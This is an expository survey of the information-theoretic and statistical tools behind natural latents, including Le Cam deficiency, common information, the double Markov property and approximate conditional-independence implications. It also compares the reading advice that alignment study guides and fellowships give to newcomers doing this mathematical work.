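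Filling in the patchy sensor's blanks with coin flips simulates the noisy sensor with a total variation error of 0.05, because the result is wrong 15% of the time instead of 10%. Blanking out a random 30% of the noisy sensor's reports simulates the patchy sensor with an error of 0.07, because 7% of the simulated reports are wrong and the patchy sensor's reports never are. These errors equal the differences in expected loss in the two decision problems above, 0.15 − 0.10 and 0.10 − 0.03. By the criterion, no simulation can have a smaller error than the corresponding difference, so the two deficiencies are 0.05 and 0.07.

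Factors of two need care here. Delatte warns that some authors define total variation as twice the quantity above. The allowed difference in risk also doubles when losses run from −1 to 1 rather than from 0 to 1. Mariucci and van Rooyen state the theorem in terms of the largest absolute loss, so their versions are safe only for losses between 0 and 1.

Exact deficiencies are rare in the literature, as Mariucci notes, but a computer can find them for small finite experiments. Van Rooyen expresses a prior-averaged version of deficiency as a linear program whose unknowns are the kernel's entries and the error sizes. The worst-case version is also a linear program. Solving these programs is a practical way to check a conjecture about small latents before trying to prove it.

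Deficiencies also obey a triangle inequality, δ(E,G) ≤ δ(E,F) + δ(F,G), so errors add along a chain of simulations. But the size of the parameter space can matter. Le Cam's *On the Information Contained in Additional Observations* (1974) studies how much information is gained by going from m to n independent observations. It bounds a related measure, called insufficiency, by the square root of 2D(n − m)/n, where D is a dimension of the parameter space. With D = 1, adding 10 observations to 1,000 gives a bound of about 0.14. In infinite-dimensional examples, the deficiency for a single extra observation can stay bounded away from zero, however many observations came before it.

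### Stochastic redundancy as approximate sufficiency

A natural latent Λ can be treated as the parameter of a statistical experiment. Each value λ gives a distribution for the pair (X1, X2), so the pair is one experiment and X1 alone is another. Exact stochastic redundancy, I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0, means that X1 is sufficient for Λ under the prior P(Λ). Someone who sees only X1 can simulate the pair by keeping X1 and drawing X2 from P(X2|X1), without knowing Λ.

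The same kernel works approximately when the redundancy error is ε nats. Given λ, the true probability of a pair is P(x1|λ)P(x2|x1,λ), and its simulated probability is P(x1|λ)P(x2|x1). Let D_λ be the KL divergence from the true distribution to the simulated one, and TV_λ their total variation. The factor P(x1|λ) cancels inside the logarithm, so

Σ P(λ) D_λ = I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ ε.

Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence in nats. The square root is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives

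Σ P(λ) TV_λ ≤ Σ P(λ) √(D_λ/2) ≤ √(ε/2).

If ε is 0.02, the average error of the simulation is at most 0.1. The easy half of the randomization criterion, averaged over λ, then implies a bound for decisions about Λ with losses between 0 and 1. For any decision rule that uses both observables, there is a rule that uses X1 alone and has an average loss at most 0.1 higher.

For Bob's hidden bit, the stochastic error is 0.171 bits, or about 0.118 nats, so the bound is 0.24. The simulation's actual error is 0.089, so the bound is loose, but it is still informative.

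This calculation, applied to a coin, casts doubt on Wentworth and Lorell's example of a die rolled in two batches of 500, for which they don't compute the error. Suppose a coin's bias is uniform on [0, 1] and we flip it in two batches of n. After the first batch, the uncertainty about the bias is roughly proportional to 1/√n. The second batch doubles the data and narrows the uncertainty by a factor of √2, which adds log₂ √2, or half a bit, of information. This is true for any large n, so longer batches don't remove the redundancy error. Half a bit is 0.35 nats, which gives a bound of 0.42 on the average simulation error.

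Rounding the bias reduces the redundancy error, because one batch is then usually enough to find the rounded value. But both batches carry information about the part that rounding removed, so coarser rounding increases the mediation error.

The conversion to total variation belongs at the end of a proof, because it can't be reversed in general. Two distributions can be very close in total variation and still have infinite KL divergence.

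### Averages and rare values

The bound of 0.1 says very little about a latent value that occurs 1% of the time. The terms P(λ)D_λ are all non-negative and add up to at most ε, so the best we can say about a single value from this argument is

TV_λ ≤ √(ε / (2P(λ))).

With ε = 0.02 and P(λ) = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound allows any error.

The error can be large. Suppose Λ records whether a machine has a fault, which happens 1% of the time. X2 is an alarm that always sounds when there is a fault and sounds 14% of the time when there isn't. X1 is a broken gauge that always shows the same reading. The redundancy error I(Λ;X2|X1) is only 0.0194 nats, even though X1 carries no information about the fault.

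The alarm sounds 14.9% of the time overall, so the kernel P(X2|X1) simulates an alarm that sounds 14.9% of the time whether or not there is a fault. The errors are:

| | Probability | Real alarm sounds | Simulated alarm sounds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.99 | 14% | 14.9% | 0.009 |
| Fault | 0.01 | 100% | 14.9% | 0.851 |
| Average | | | | 0.017 |

The average error is well within the bound of 0.1, but the simulation nearly always misses a fault. Deficiency does not depend on how rare faults are. By this measure, the best simulated alarm sounds 57% of the time and is off by 0.43 whether or not there is a fault. The deficiency of the gauge relative to the gauge and alarm together is therefore 0.43, which correctly shows that the gauge is a poor substitute for the pair.

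A worst-case guarantee requires D_λ to be small for every λ. *On statistical Calderón problems* (2019) lists the corresponding inequality among its tools. For two experiments with the same outcomes, the Le Cam distance is at most the largest value of √(D_θ/2), where D_θ is the KL divergence at θ. A bound on the average D_λ gives such a guarantee only if no latent value is too rare. If the latent has k equally likely values and the average is at most ε, then every TV_λ is at most √(kε/2), but this bound is useless when k is large.

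The average is reasonable for Alice and Bob if they care about expected performance on data from the distribution they agree on. If they care most about rare events, or expect the frequencies of the latent's values to change, they need a bound on each D_λ, which the standard natural-latent conditions don't provide.

### Which parts of Le Cam to read

Only part of *Asymptotic methods in statistical decision theory* (1986) is relevant to problems with a fixed amount of data. The table groups the book's chapters based on their titles and section headings.

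| Chapter or section | Subject | Use for finite errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experiments, transitions, decision procedures | Definitions, in very general form |
| 2 | Deficiencies and distances | The randomization criterion (Theorem 2, page 20) |
| 3.3, 3.7 | Two-valued parameters; the Blackwell-Sherman-Stein theorem | Exact comparison |
| 4 | Basic inequalities | Total variation, Hellinger distance, conditional distributions |
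| 5 | Sufficiency and insufficiency | The closest match to redundancy |
| 12.2, 14.2 | Conditional distributions; a lemma on approximate sufficiency | Worth consulting |
| 6, 7 | Contiguity; limit theorems | Large samples only |
| 10, 11 | Asymptotic normality, local and global | Large samples only |
| 16, 17 | Independent observations | Mostly large samples |

One sequence of distributions is contiguous to another if any sequence of events whose probability goes to zero under the second also has probability going to zero under the first. Local asymptotic normality means that, with enough data, telling nearby parameter values apart becomes like estimating the mean of a normal distribution. Both ideas are central to modern statistics, but they can wait because they describe limits and don't give an error for a particular sample size. The chapters on invariance (8), Gaussian and Poisson experiments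 (9), sequential experiments (13) and sums of random variables (15) can also wait.

Even the relevant chapters are hard to read. Le Cam replaces Markov kernels with more general "transitions" between abstract vector spaces, which avoids technical problems with infinite sets. On finite sets, a Markov kernel is a table of probabilities, so the extra generality doesn't help. In *Some thoughts on Le Cam's statistical decision theory*, Pollard (2011) admits to skipping the key sections of Le Cam's 1969 lecture notes on the first few attempts, mistakenly thinking they were unimportant.

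There are several easier ways in:

- van Rooyen restricts the theory to finite sets, which suits most natural-latent proofs, and includes the prior-averaged deficiency used above.
- Delatte's seven pages of notes say where to find each result in the larger books.
- Mariucci's survey, free on arXiv, uses ordinary Markov kernels and collects ways to bound the Le Cam distance. Its later sections are about large samples.
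- Le Cam and Yang's *Asymptotics in Statistics* is a shorter and gentler book than Le Cam's. Chapter 2, "Experiments, Deficiencies, Distances", is the one to read.
- QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* is a free introductory lecture with a Bayesian interpretation.

Erik Torgersen's *Comparison of Statistical Experiments* (1991) is a specialist reference that gives a version of the randomization criterion for general spaces (Corollary 6.4.4). Aad van der Vaart's 2002 article *The Statistical Work of Lucien Le Cam* also covers the criterion, using a convention that doubles total variation. His textbook *Asymptotic Statistics* (1998) is mainly useful for large samples. Maxim Raginsky's five-page *Shannon Meets Blackwell and Le Cam* (2011) connects statistical experiments to channels and codes, so it is a natural next step after Cover and Thomas.

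Wentworth and Lorell cite none of this literature. Their paper's five references are Quine on rival theories that make the same predictions, Pearl on causality, and three works on neural networks. Research on how variables share information is more closely connected to this literature. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017), for example, cites Blackwell, Le Cam, Torgersen and Raginsky alongside papers on "unique" and "extractable shared" information.

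## Common information, and when exact independence rules survive small errors

A deterministic natural latent contains exactly what two observables have in common. Information theorists have had two measures of common content since the 1970s. The measures agree only when an exact natural latent exists. When none exists, the gaps between them show how large the errors must be. Researchers have since studied which rules about exact independence still hold, up to a constant factor, when each independence condition has a small error.

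### Two measures of what variables share

In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much randomness two people can agree on without communicating, if one sees X1 and the other sees X2. Each applies a function to what they see, and the results must match with probability 1. The Gács-Körner common information is the largest possible entropy of the result:

K = max H(f1(X1)) such that f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1.

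Aaron Wyner's 1975 definition starts from mediation instead. It is the least information about the observables that an exact mediator W can carry:

C = min I(W;X1,X2) such that I(X1;X2|W) = 0.

*On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) explains how to read K directly from a graph. The graph has a dot for each value of X1 and each value of X2, and a line joins two dots if their values can occur together. The two functions must take the same value on joined dots, so they are constant on each connected piece of the graph. The most informative functions possible therefore identify the piece and nothing more. If X1 and X2 are the home towns of two people who always come from the same country, the piece is the country.

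Mutual information lies between the two measures. Let W be the name of the piece. Both observables determine it, so

I(X1;X2) = I(X1,W;X2) = I(W;X2) + I(X1;X2|W) = K + I(X1;X2|W).

For C, the chain rule gives an identity that holds for any latent W:

I(W;X1,X2) = I(X1;X2) + I(W;X1|X2) + I(W;X2|X1) − I(X1;X2|W).

The last term is zero for an exact mediator, so C is at least I(X1;X2).

Both gaps are natural-latent errors. I(X1;X2) − K is the smallest mediation error of any latent that each observable determines exactly. C − I(X1;X2) is the smallest total of the two stochastic redundancy errors that an exact mediator can have. For Alice and Bob's bits, which disagree 10% of the time, K is 0 because every combination can occur. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) quotes Wyner's formula for this case, which gives C = 0.873 bits. The optimal W is Bob's hidden bit. C exceeds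 the mutual information of 0.531 bits by 0.342 bits, which is the sum of the hidden bit's two redundancy errors.

If K equals the mutual information, the name of the piece mediates exactly and has no redundancy errors, so it is a deterministic natural latent. C then equals the mutual information too. For example, if two random strings share their first k bits and are otherwise independent, K, C and the mutual information all equal k. Conversely, if C equals the mutual information, some W mediates exactly and meets both stochastic redundancy conditions. A further step turns that W into a deterministic latent.

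### The double Markov property

That step is an exercise, Problem 16.25, in Imre Csiszár and János Körner's textbook. Suppose Λ is exactly redundant in the stochastic sense, so I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0 and I(Λ;X1|X2) = 0. Then some variable W is a function of X1 and also of X2, and Λ is independent of (X1,X2) given W.

Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), in *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points*, give a short proof. For any pair (x1,x2) that can occur, the two assumptions say that

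P(Λ|x1,x2) = P(Λ|x1) = P(Λ|x2).

Let W be this distribution over Λ, treated as a label. Either x1 or x2 alone determines W. Once we know W, we know the distribution of Λ, so the observables add no information about Λ.

If Λ mediates, so does W:

I(X1;X2|W) = I(X1;X2|W,Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ).

The equality holds because Λ is independent of both observables given W, and the inequality holds because W is a function of X1. So whenever an exact stochastic natural latent exists, an exact deterministic one does too. Wentworth and Lorell's post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrates this with a picture of blocks, where the block label is the deterministic latent.

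The argument tolerates a mediation error, which passes to W without growing, but redundancy errors break it. If P(Λ|x1) and P(Λ|x2) differ slightly, the two people compute different labels. Small differences can also add up along a chain of values, until the labels at the two ends have little in common. The approximate theorem needed another method, and a valid proof appeared only in 2026.

### Small amounts of noise

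Gács-Körner information changes abruptly when rare combinations become possible. The table gives all three quantities, in bits, for a fair bit and a noisy copy of it.

| Probability that the bits differ | Gács-Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a flip probability of 0.001, K has already fallen from 1 to 0, even though the copy latent's only error is 0.011 bits. Wyner's measure, by contrast, is uniformly continuous in the joint distribution, according to *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014).

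Suppose the two people see n independent copies of X1 and X2 and want to agree on a long string. Each may have some uncertainty about the string, as long as the uncertainty per copy goes to zero as n grows. Gács and Körner proved that they can still agree on at most K bits per copy. For the bits that differ one time in a thousand, K is zero. If we instead allow a fixed uncertainty of 0.011 bits per copy, they can share a full bit per copy. Natural-latent theorems allow fixed errors of this kind.

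### A lower bound on the errors

Csirmaz (2023), in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, studies the set of triples

(I(X1;Λ|X2), I(X2;Λ|X1), I(X1;X2|Λ))

for all possible latents Λ. These are exactly the three errors of a stochastic natural latent. Information theorists call the set the "tension region", and knowing its shape helps in a numerical search. Latents with |X1||X2| + 3 values are enough to reach every point, where |X1| and |X2| count the values of the observables, so two bits need at most seven.

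The region is also convex. If we choose between two latents with a coin flip and include the result in the new latent, each of the three errors is the average of the original latents' errors. Leaving out the result can increase the mediation error, as we saw earlier.

The region contains the origin only if an exact natural latent exists. Otherwise there is some positive total error that no latent can beat. Csirmaz proves this using an inequality that Makarychev and colleagues published in 2002. For any two extra variables U and V,

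I(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1;X2|U) + I(X1;X2|V) + I(U;V) + (the three errors of Λ).

So to show that no good latent exists, it is enough to find a U and a V that make the first three terms on the right small.

*On the Non-robustness of Essentially Conditional Information Inequalities* (Kaced and Romashchenko, 2012) gives an example that shows how strong this bound can be. The example uses arithmetic modulo a prime q. Let X1 be a random non-vertical line, and let U and V be two points chosen independently on it. Let X2 be a random parabola that meets the line at exactly those points, or touches it if they coincide. The line and the parabola share 1 − 1/q bits, because a random line would miss the parabola about half the time. Given either point, the line and the parabola are independent. The two points share only (log₂ q)/q bits.

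With q = 101, the line and the parabola have 0.990 bits of mutual information, and by the inequality every latent has a total error of at least 0.924 bits. The constant latent has an error of 0.990 bits, so no latent does much better than a constant. Alice's and Bob's bits at a flip probability of 0.001 have almost the same mutual information, but one latent for them has a total error of only about 0.010 bits. We therefore can't determine from mutual information alone whether a shared concept exists.

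### Implications that survive small errors

Kenig and Suciu (2018) study approximate independence in *Integrity Constraints Revisited* because database software often learns rules from data that only roughly obey them. They start with an exact implication: if certain conditional mutual informations are all zero, then another one is zero too. The implication "relaxes" with factor λ if, for every distribution, the conditional mutual information in the conclusion is at most λ times the sum of those in the premises.

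Here is an implication that relaxes. If A is independent of B, and A is independent of C given B, then A is independent of C. The chain rule gives

I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B,C) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B),

so the factor is 1.

Kenig and Suciu also found a large class of implications that a reader can check without finding a proof. In this class, each premise is either a functional dependence, such as H(R|X1) = 0, or an independence that mentions every variable in the problem. The reader sets each variable to either a constant or a copy of one fair coin, and tries every combination. If no combination satisfies the premises and violates the conclusion, the implication holds for every distribution. If the conclusion is a functional dependence, the implication relaxes with factor 1.

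The mediator theorem almost fits this form. Take the premises I(X1,R;X2|M) = 0, H(R|X1) = 0 and H(R|X2) = 0, with the conclusion H(R|M) = 0. A counterexample would need R to be the coin and M to be constant. Then X1 and X2 must both be the coin, so they share a bit given M, which violates the first premise. There is no counterexample, so

H(R|M) ≤ I(X1,R;X2|M) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2).

The first term on the right is at most I(X1;X2|M) + H(R|X1). This gives the earlier bound, except that it counts H(R|X1) twice.

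*Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Kenig, 2023) improved some of the factors and added results for graphs. In the table, n is the number of variables, and |A| and |B| are the numbers of variables in groups A and B.

| Premises | Conclusion | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Functional dependences, and independences that mention every variable | A functional dependence | 1 |
| The same | I(A;B\|C) = 0 | the smaller of \|A\| and \|B\| |
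| Independences with no conditioning | I(A;B\|C) = 0 | the smaller of \|A\| and \|B\| |
| The independences that define a Bayes net | Any independence that follows from them | 1 |
| Any, if Shannon's basic inequalities prove the implication | Any | at most (2ⁿ)! |

A Bayes net is a diagram of arrows in which each variable, given its parents, is independent of the other variables that come before it. The d-separation test identifies further independences that follow from the arrows. Kenig's result shows that the error in any of these further independences is at most the sum of the errors in the independences that define the net. Natural-latent proofs that manipulate such diagrams rely on bounds of the same kind.

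The constant guaranteed in the last row, (2ⁿ)!, may be too large to be useful. For four variables, it is about 21 trillion. Kenig and Suciu know of an implication that needs a factor of 3, and the gap between 3 and (2ⁿ)! remains open.

### Implications that don't relax

Under the intersection rule, if A is independent of B given C, and independent of C given B, then A is independent of B and C together. By the double Markov property, this is true if the graph of B's and C's possible values is connected, because W is then constant. If every combination of values has positive probability, the graph is connected and the rule holds.

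Kenig proved that even then the rule doesn't relax. The counterexample centers on three nearly identical bits. The combinations 000 and 111 each have probability 1/2 − 3y, and the other six each have probability y. With y = 0.001, each premise has an error of 0.013 bits, but A shares 0.975 bits with B and C together, so any valid factor must be at least 38. With y at one in a million, it must be at least about 15,000, and no finite factor works for all y.

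This failure to relax is a problem for undirected graphical models, which use the intersection rule to turn independences between pairs of variables into independences between larger groups. It helps with natural latents, because two bits with a little noise may still share a very good approximate concept even though the intersection rule implies they cannot share an exact one. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) leaves open whether the rule relaxes, after a suitable correction for common information, for algorithmic information, which measures a string by the length of its shortest program.

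Some implications fail to relax even though they hold for every distribution. Kenig and Suciu, adapting an example by Kaced and Romashchenko, use four premises:

I(C;D|A) = I(C;D|B) = I(A;B) = I(B;C|D) = 0.

Together the premises imply I(C;D) = 0. In the counterexample, ABCD takes the values 0000 and 0101 with probability 1/2 − ε each, and 1010 and 1100 with probability ε each. The first three premises hold exactly. With ε = 0.01, the fourth has an error of 0.00029 bits, and I(C;D) is 0.0098 bits, about 34 times that error. Halving ε roughly doubles the ratio.

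A weaker bound is still available. František Matúš proved a family of inequalities, one for each whole number k, which together imply that if the premise errors add up to s, then

I(C;D) ≤ (k+3)s/2 + I(B;D|C)/k.

Choosing the best k gives a bound of roughly √(2s·I(B;D|C)) when s is small. This bound goes to zero with s, but only as fast as √s, and it can grow with the size of the variables. Kenig and Suciu proved that every implication of this general type, provided it also holds for limits of entropies, has a bound with an extra term that we can make as small as we like by accepting a larger factor.

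Kaced and Romashchenko found worse cases. Zhang and Yeung proved in 1997 that if A and B are independent, and also independent given C, then

I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B).

In the line-and-parabola example, let A and B be the points, C the line and D the parabola. With q = 101, the only error in the premises is I(A;B) = 0.066 bits, but the left side of the inequality is 0.990 and the right side is 0. Kaced and Romashchenko took many copies and compressed away the dependence between the points. This made the premise errors per copy vanish while the inequality still failed by a fixed amount, so even a square-root bound is impossible here.

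One of their results concerns redundancy directly. If Λ is exactly redundant, then for any variable V,

I(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(X1;X2|V) + I(Λ;V).

The proof uses the double Markov property. The inequality still holds approximately when the redundancy errors are small, but the violation is not bounded by a constant multiple of those errors. Errors of order ε³ can make it fail by about 2.9ε² bits. Adding all three natural-latent errors to the right side makes it true for every distribution. The result is the inequality that Zhang and Yeung published in 1998, the first known inequality that does not follow from Shannon's. The bound therefore must include the mediation error, even though the exact statement needs no assumption about mediation.

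These counterexamples don't rule out a constant factor for turning stochastic natural latents into deterministic ones, because they concern inequalities between given variables, while the conversion theorem lets us construct a new variable.

### Condensation

A natural latent is one variable, but shared information often comes in layers. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation handles this case, and Abram Demski's introduction, *Condensation*, notes that its goals and methods resemble those of natural latents. A LessWrong post from March 2026, *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, works out the mathematical connection. Its example has 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. Points in a cluster share its center, clusters in a group have nearby centers, and all the clusters have roughly the same shape.

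Condensation allows a separate latent for each subset of the observables. The score of a set of observables is the sum of the entropies of the latents that contribute to any of them, each conditional on the latents above it. The score can't be less than the joint entropy of the observables. In a perfect condensation the two are equal for every set, which requires that each observable determine every latent that contributes to it.

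A natural latent whose errors are at most ε gives a condensation whose scores are at most 2ε too high. In the other direction, all the latents in a condensation that contribute to more than one observable together form a "weak" natural latent, which we can recover after removing any one observable. We get an ordinary natural latent, which we can recover from any one observable alone, only if nearly all the shared information is in the latent common to all the observables.

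Condensation also has an agreement theorem. Given two perfect condensations of the same observables, each latent in one is a function of the matching latent in the other and the latents above it. Agreement between two exact natural latents is a special case.

### Where the textbooks cover this

Csiszár and Körner's *Information Theory: Coding Theorems for Discrete Memoryless Systems* (1981) is the standard reference for the double Markov property, but it is a demanding book to read for one exercise. Boege's paper is an easier introduction, and its third section covers the graph, the property and the intersection rule. Section 25.3 of Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook covers Wyner's common information. Yu and Tan's survey *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) covers both measures and proves the inequalities between them and the conditions for equality.

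Raymond Yeung's *A First Course in Information Theory* (2002) is the book to read on which inequalities follow from Shannon's. Yeung's program ITIP checks whether a proposed inequality does. Kenig and Suciu used it to confirm the implication that needs a factor of 3. ITIP is worth running on any conjectured natural-latent bound before looking for a proof by hand. A bound that fails the check may still be true, but proving it will take more than chain rules and non-negativity.

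## What alignment study guides told newcomers to read, 2021 to 2025

Several alignment researchers have published reading lists for people who want to do this kind of mathematical work. Two of the lists include Cover and Thomas but recommend different chapters.

John Wentworth's *Study Guide*, posted in 2021, four years before the natural latents paper, covers subjects from data structures to synthetic biology. He values information theory for turning intuitions into mathematics, especially intuitions about agents, but he knows of no really good source on it. He has used the MIT lectures "Information Theory and Entropy", which are long and touch on physics. He keeps Cover and Thomas as a reference, mainly for the chapters on betting and portfolios. He warns that one textbook, which he doesn't name and which was about 50 years old at the time, is "notoriously terrible", and he advises anyone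 wading through lots of analysis to find a different book.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023) has a narrower purpose. Her agenda is to build a mathematical theory of AI agents and how to align them, largely from learning theory and computational complexity. She lists eight books as general mathematical background, including Cover and Thomas, "especially chapter 2", and Rick Durrett's *Probability: Theory and Examples*, especially chapters 4 to 6.

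Natural-latent proofs need chapter 2 of Cover and Thomas rather than the chapters on betting and portfolios, but the betting chapter helps explain what an error in bits means. A gambler who splits a bankroll among the possible outcomes in proportion to probabilities Q, when the true probabilities are P, gives up D(P‖Q) bits of growth per bet, where one bit is a doubling of the bankroll. Natural-latent errors are KL divergences, so each is also a betting loss. For example, someone who bets on Bob's hidden bit after seeing one reading instead of both gives up 0.171 bits per bet. Seeing both would make the bankroll's growth factor about 13% higher on each bet.

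*A Guide to MIRI's Research*, an older guide by Soares, recommends set theory, logic, probability and decision theory to people who hope to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It mentions information theory only once, as a subject that discrete mathematics makes easier to learn.

| Guide | Date | Later changes | Advice on information theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 2015 or earlier | Light edits; notes in 2016, 2019 and 2022 point to newer material | None |
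| *Study Guide* | 2021 | A repaired link to a game theory book | MIT lectures; Cover and Thomas as a reference |
| *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* | 2023 | Kosoy keeps it more or less current | Cover and Thomas, especially chapter 2 |

### Breadth or assigned chapters

Wentworth argues that studying any one topic has diminishing returns. The first exposure or two teaches a student the field's questions and tools, and a student who knows that a tool exists can look up the details later. He is also writing for people who work on problems that nobody yet understands. He reasons that if a field's own tools were enough, its problems would already be understood, so the missing tools must come from elsewhere. So he recommends learning many tools, each just well enough to recognize where it might apply, and trying each new one on a standing list of 10 to 20 hard problems.

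Kosoy's list is for people who have already chosen an agenda and need to understand its existing results. She knows which tools those results use, so she can name chapters or parts for six of the eight background books. She calls the list flawed and admits she hasn't read every entry cover to cover.

The two differ less in practice than they seem to. Chapter 2 of Cover and Thomas is about thirty pages long, hardly more than a first exposure. Wentworth also assigns chapters when he admires a book enough, and he tells everyone to read at least chapters 1 to 4 and 20 of E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, which he has read in full.

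Wentworth and Kosoy disagree about learning theory, the study of how much data a learner needs. Much of Kosoy's list is learning theory. When a reader asked Wentworth about the field, he replied that he knew of no practically useful result in its history, though he said this might be his own ignorance. The disagreement doesn't matter much for bounds on natural latents, because learning theory mostly bounds the errors that come from having a finite sample, while the errors of a natural latent are properties of a distribution that both agents already know. It would matter to someone who had to estimate those errors from data.

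Some of Wentworth's readers objected to the emphasis on breadth. One proposed studying at most three small topics in extreme depth, partly because people who only study the basics learn not to look at details. Another thought nobody could cover the whole list in a reasonable time and that finding a good mentor would work better. Wentworth says most of the list took him five or six years, starting in high school, and that nobody needs all of it.

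The objection about details is partly right here. Someone who skims Fano's inequality, for example, may not notice that natural-latent work usually needs its reverse, and so may not know to look it up later.

Soares takes a middle position. He recommends learning the basics, then choosing one research topic and studying it in depth, and asks readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away". A 2019 note at the top of his guide quotes Scott Garrabrant, another researcher at the institute, who found the introductory class in every subfield of mathematics helpful and the later classes much less so. One student with a grant for six months of self-study combined the guides, picking topics that sounded interesting from Soares's list and Wentworth's.

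### How much analysis to learn

Wentworth tells students to skip the core courses in analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus. He agrees that alignment theory requires proofs and that colleges often teach proof-writing in the first analysis course, but he considers the rest of that course mostly useless in practice. Measure theory extends analysis to probability on infinite sets, and he picked up what he needed of it from mathematical finance. Kosoy, by contrast, assigns the first four chapters of Erwin Kreyszig's introduction to functional analysis. Durrett's book is a graduate text built on measure theory.

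For natural latents over finite sets, Wentworth is mostly right, because the proofs need only finite sums. But a reader who followed his advice about books full of analysis would soon put down Le Cam's monograph, and might never learn about deficiency without an introduction limited to finite sets, such as van Rooyen's.

Analysis teaches a habit that is useful even for finite sets. A commenter on Wentworth's guide thought the main benefit of the subject was practice with statements that begin "for any epsilon". The order of such quantifiers can determine whether an error bound is useful. In Kenig's counterexample to the intersection rule, each noise level has a factor that works, but no single factor works for all levels. Students learn the same distinction when they compare continuity with uniform continuity.

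Kosoy's list gives no edition for Durrett, so her choice of chapters needs checking against the reader's copy. In the fourth edition, chapters 4 to 6 cover random walks, martingales and Markov chains. In the fifth, they cover martingales, Markov chains and ergodic theorems. Martingales are models of fair games, and ergodic theorems concern long-run averages, so neither has much to do with a single pair of observables. In either edition, the parts worth reading are the general definition of conditional expectation, at the start of the martingale chapter, and the definition of transition probabilities on general spaces, in the Markov chain chapter. These transition probabilities are the general Markov kernels missing from Cover and Thomas.

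### What natural-latent research has needed

Wentworth and Lorell cite no information theory textbook in their 2025 paper, and the proofs don't depend on one, because the appendices derive the rules they use from the chain rule for KL divergence and the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Both facts are in chapter 2 of Cover and Thomas, so a reader who had followed only Kosoy's advice on information theory could check the derivations. Wentworth's guide shows that he had nonetheless used at least one such textbook.

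The paper also has an exercise that is a good test of whether someone has read enough. In the example with two batches of coin flips, the reader must reduce the bound from about 0.12 bits to 0.058 by keeping the two redundancy errors separate. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the errors is zero, and the version of the mediator theorem with separate errors, proved above from chapter 2, then gives the smaller bound.

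More recent work supports the case for breadth. *Introduction*, a 2026 post that opens a series on Gaussian natural latents, reports that information theorists had characterized the natural-latent conditions exactly 50 years earlier, and that others had recently solved the Gaussian case. Most of the author's work was recognizing that others had already done the hard part and translating it. The problem was one of Wentworth's own, and this outcome is what his argument predicts.

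A student who read broadly from his list might still not have found that literature, though. The post connects natural latents to Wyner's common information, but Cover and Thomas, the only general information theory textbook that Wentworth or Kosoy names, uses "common information" for something else.

The same post gives a reason to read more than chapter 2 of Cover and Thomas. Any two Gaussian vectors can be rotated so that their dependence splits into separate pairs of correlated components. According to the post, the best approximate natural latent reduces every strong correlation to a common level, which the author calls a "waterline", and ignores the weak ones.

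Section 10.3 of Cover and Thomas, in the chapter on rate distortion, has a similar solution to a different problem, compressing several independent Gaussian signals while keeping the total squared error within a limit. The best method describes each strong signal until its remaining variance falls to a common level and doesn't describe the weak signals at all. Cover and Thomas call this reverse water-filling. Someone working only with discrete latents can still skip the chapter, but this section is worth reading for Gaussian latents.

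### Newer courses and what the lists leave out

Dovetail, a research group that studies the mathematics of agents, has run fellowships on problems like these. Its call for applications (Dovetail, 2025) lists information theory and measure theory among the group's main fields and suggests the deterministic natural latents problem as a possible project. It has no reading list. Applicants need the "mathematical maturity" for graduate-level research, but the group considers no particular knowledge essential. New members usually take about six weeks to get up to speed. A later call (Dovetail, 2026) repeats these points.

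Harwood, the Alfred of "Alfred and Jeremy", writes that the two group members started their natural latents project partly to get experience with the proofs. Wentworth likewise ends his guide by urging readers to try each tool on their own problems.

The theory track at MATS, a 10-week fellowship in AI safety, also asks for skills, such as fluency with proofs and probability, and assigns no books on information theory. But Kosoy gives her list to the MATS fellows she mentors and teaches from it at PIBBSS, another research fellowship. In October 2025 she posted recorded lectures on statistical learning theory for people who need background for her agenda. In January 2025 Gergely and Kōshin offered an online course, described in *Announcement*, that also focused on learning theory, including bandits (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs) and the number of examples a learner needs.

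Iliad has released teaching materials, including lecture notes and exercises with solutions, for a month-long alignment course aimed at people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The April 2026 course had 20 one-day modules, including one on abstractions and latents, according to Iliad's description. That module is the logical place for a newcomer to natural latents to start. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course for 2026–27, already includes the Iliad curriculum in its suggested reading.

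None of the three study guides recommends a source on statistical experiments or deficiency, or one chosen for its inequalities between divergences. The Dovetail and MATS calls and the comments on Wentworth's guide don't recommend one either. One commenter did propose Li and Vitányi's textbook on algorithmic information theory, and Wentworth replied that he had read it early on and forgotten to include it. That book would help someone who wanted to define natural latents for individual strings, but it is not the place to learn how KL divergence bounds total variation.

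Kosoy's list does include a book that covers some of these inequalities, *Bandit Algorithms* by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári. She recommends parts II, III, V and VIII, but the relevant chapter, chapter 14, is in part IV. It introduces KL divergence and proves the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which implies that total variation is at most 1 − ½e^(−D) when the KL divergence is D nats. Pinsker's inequality gives a much tighter bound for small D, but at D = 2 its bound is 1, which total variation never exceeds anyway, while the Bretagnolle-Huber bound is about 0.93.

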